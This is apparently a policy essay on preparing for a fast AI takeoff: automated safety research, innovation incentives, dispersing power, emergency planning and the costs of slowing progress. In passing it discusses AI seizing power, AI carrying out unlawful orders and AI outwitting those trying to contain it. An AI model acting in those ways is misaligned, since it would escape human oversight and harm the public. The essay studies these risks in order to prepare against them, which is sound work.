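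The essay *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It argues that researchers could let models try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and have the models replicate them repeatedly. Replication would catch lucky results but would not reveal that a test measures the wrong thing.

Slow feedback is a further problem. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has been working for days. They warn that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automated research would then advance both but still leave safety further behind.

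The claim that automated research can reduce known, measurable failures is graded "observed in AI", but the claim that it could keep safety ahead during a takeoff is graded "argued only".

### Steering what gets built

Companies mostly build what they expect to sell, which may not include better defences or treatments for diseases of the poor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use tax incentives, prizes, free computing time and advance market commitments to draw research towards such goals. Under an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product at an agreed price if someone develops it.

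In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, and manufacturers later supplied them to dozens of poorer countries. Those vaccines were already far along in development, so the case is better evidence that purchase commitments lead companies to manufacture products than that they lead companies to invent them. Prizes and purchase commitments also need a clear definition of success, which is easier to write for a vaccine than for a safe AI system.

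Computing time could become the most powerful of these tools. If AI does the research, allocating chips to a problem also assigns researchers to it. The low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate is 2 million AI researchers for one leading developer, so even then 1% of its compute would supply 20,000. Taking that 1% from the company's work on capabilities would also slow that work slightly.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could guide innovation so that it creates better-paid jobs. In an earlier draft (2020), they reject the idea that "blind technological forces" determine the outcome. In their model, a company develops a technology as long as doing so raises its profits, whatever happens to workers' pay. If the government cannot simply redistribute income, it taxes technologies that lower poorer people's earnings and subsidises those that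 raise them.

Their 2026 version adds that as AI makes human work less valuable, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point redistributing income helps more. A fast takeoff might reach that point before new taxes had much effect on what companies built.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, found that temporary taxes and subsidies could redirect innovation from dirty technology to clean technology if clean inputs could replace dirty ones easily enough. The same condition would matter for AI. A modest subsidy might be enough to shift development towards a safer system that does nearly the same work as a riskier one, but not towards a safer system that does far less.

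Purchase commitments are graded "observed in other technologies", and taxes and subsidies that redirect innovation are graded "modelled". Neither model includes a takeoff, so the claim that steering innovation would make a takeoff safer is graded "argued only".

### Keeping power dispersed

Courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain a government only if it cannot easily outmanoeuvre all of them. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. It could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A president planning to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse orders that AI systems in their jobs might carry out.

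MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger could come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because helping people who already hold power would be easier for AI. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

Other proposals concern how governments use AI. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, publishing the rules for how those systems behave, and buying AI tools that help one branch of government check another. Citizens and campaign groups would get access to systems good enough to detect and contest abuses. Some questions need an answer in advance, such as what an AI system should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

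People have more reason to agree to share the gains before they know who will win. Most would prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous fortune to a 20% chance of all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could strike such a bargain now, but that the winner would have no reason to offer it later. The loser would still need some assurance that the winner would keep its word.

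Wider access can also give dangerous abilities to more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse would share AI advice widely but withhold knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Letting people use a model is therefore safer than publishing it, because anyone could modify a published model or use it to start another research loop.

A fast takeoff would make power harder to disperse. If the leader progressed ten times as fast as today, the four-month gap between open and closed models would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

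Independent checks on powerful government tools are graded "observed in other technologies" because courts in many countries must approve wiretaps. The claim that such checks would survive a takeoff is graded "argued only".

### Preparing institutions in advance

Some work cannot wait for better AI, because treaties and new agencies can take years to set up, and the officials in charge when a takeoff begins may have years left in their terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance in AI may look too small to justify a response. The reporting duties and embedded evaluators proposed for AI companies could provide evidence that the trigger had been reached.

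An emergency plan could specify who may act and which procedures they can shorten. During the covid pandemic, a key US meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may be a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. A government could decide in advance when to waive such a rule.

Chan and colleagues recommend plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, along with war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Such exercises can reveal gaps in preparation, which then have to be fixed. A 2016 exercise showed that Britain was not ready for a severe flu pandemic, and many of the resulting recommendations had not been fully carried out when covid arrived.

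Officials could also respond faster with good AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could arrange secure access and train staff before a crisis. The tools would save less time if leaders ignored unwelcome advice, and they could make decisions worse if their advice was slanted toward what leaders wanted to hear.

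Governments know little about how well they would cope with a fast takeoff. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build that resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Emergency plans and exercises are graded "observed in other technologies", but the claim that they would work at the speed of a takeoff is graded "argued only".

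### Defences that depend on physical work

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Better AI would have saved almost no time in designing Moderna's covid vaccine. Scientists settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after eleven months of testing and manufacturing.

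The table uses the earlier example of one new threat a year and defences that take a year to build. AI makes threats arrive ten times as often, but it also does part of the defensive work ten times as fast.

| Share of defensive work that AI speeds up | Time to build a defence | New threats in that time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 months | 1 |
| 90% | 2.3 months | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 5.5 |
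| 10% | 10.9 months | 9.1 |

Defences against hacking are probably near the top of the table, because AI can find and repair software flaws as well as exploit them, though organisations still have to install the repairs. Vaccines are nearer the bottom.

Governments can do some of the physical work early. Masks, better ventilation and spare vaccine factories would help against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. But a factory has to exist before the takeoff to be much use during it, and nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unknown virus. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. A company could hold back a model with dangerous biological abilities until it had good safeguards against misuse, though this would itself be a small slowdown.

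### Is preparation enough without slowing?

People who want a slowdown, such as Lifland, can use the same arithmetic. If threats arrive ten times as often and institutions respond twice as fast, five threats still appear for every defence. Also halving the speed of AI progress would reduce that to two and a half. Preparation may help least if a company loses control of a system that can outwit the people trying to contain it.

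Besides preparation, Chan and colleagues want ways to pace automated research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list slowing an intelligence explosion among their options. One of their suggestions is to start the explosion sooner, which resembles Altman's argument about chips but applies to software. If researchers found more of the possible improvements now, fewer would remain when AI took over the research. But starting sooner would also bring the dangers forward and leave less time to prepare.

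### The cost of delayed benefits

Slowing down would delay benefits too. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other advances forward by years or decades. Technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. At that rate, people become about 2.7 times as rich in a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so some of the benefits might reduce the risks.

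Delaying a takeoff could lead to many deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a takeoff led to its eradication, a six-month delay could mean about 300,000 more deaths. The number would be smaller if clinical trials and factories were the bottleneck, because discoveries would have to wait for them anyway. It would also depend on the kind of slowdown, since a waiting period would disrupt medical research less than a broad ban.

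Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the benefits of a takeoff were equally valuable every year for a century, and a disaster would destroy them all, a one-year delay would lose 1% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point. A person with a fatal illness might reasonably want a larger reduction. Nobody has measured how much a one-year delay would improve safety, and it might help very little if nobody improved defences or safety research during that year.
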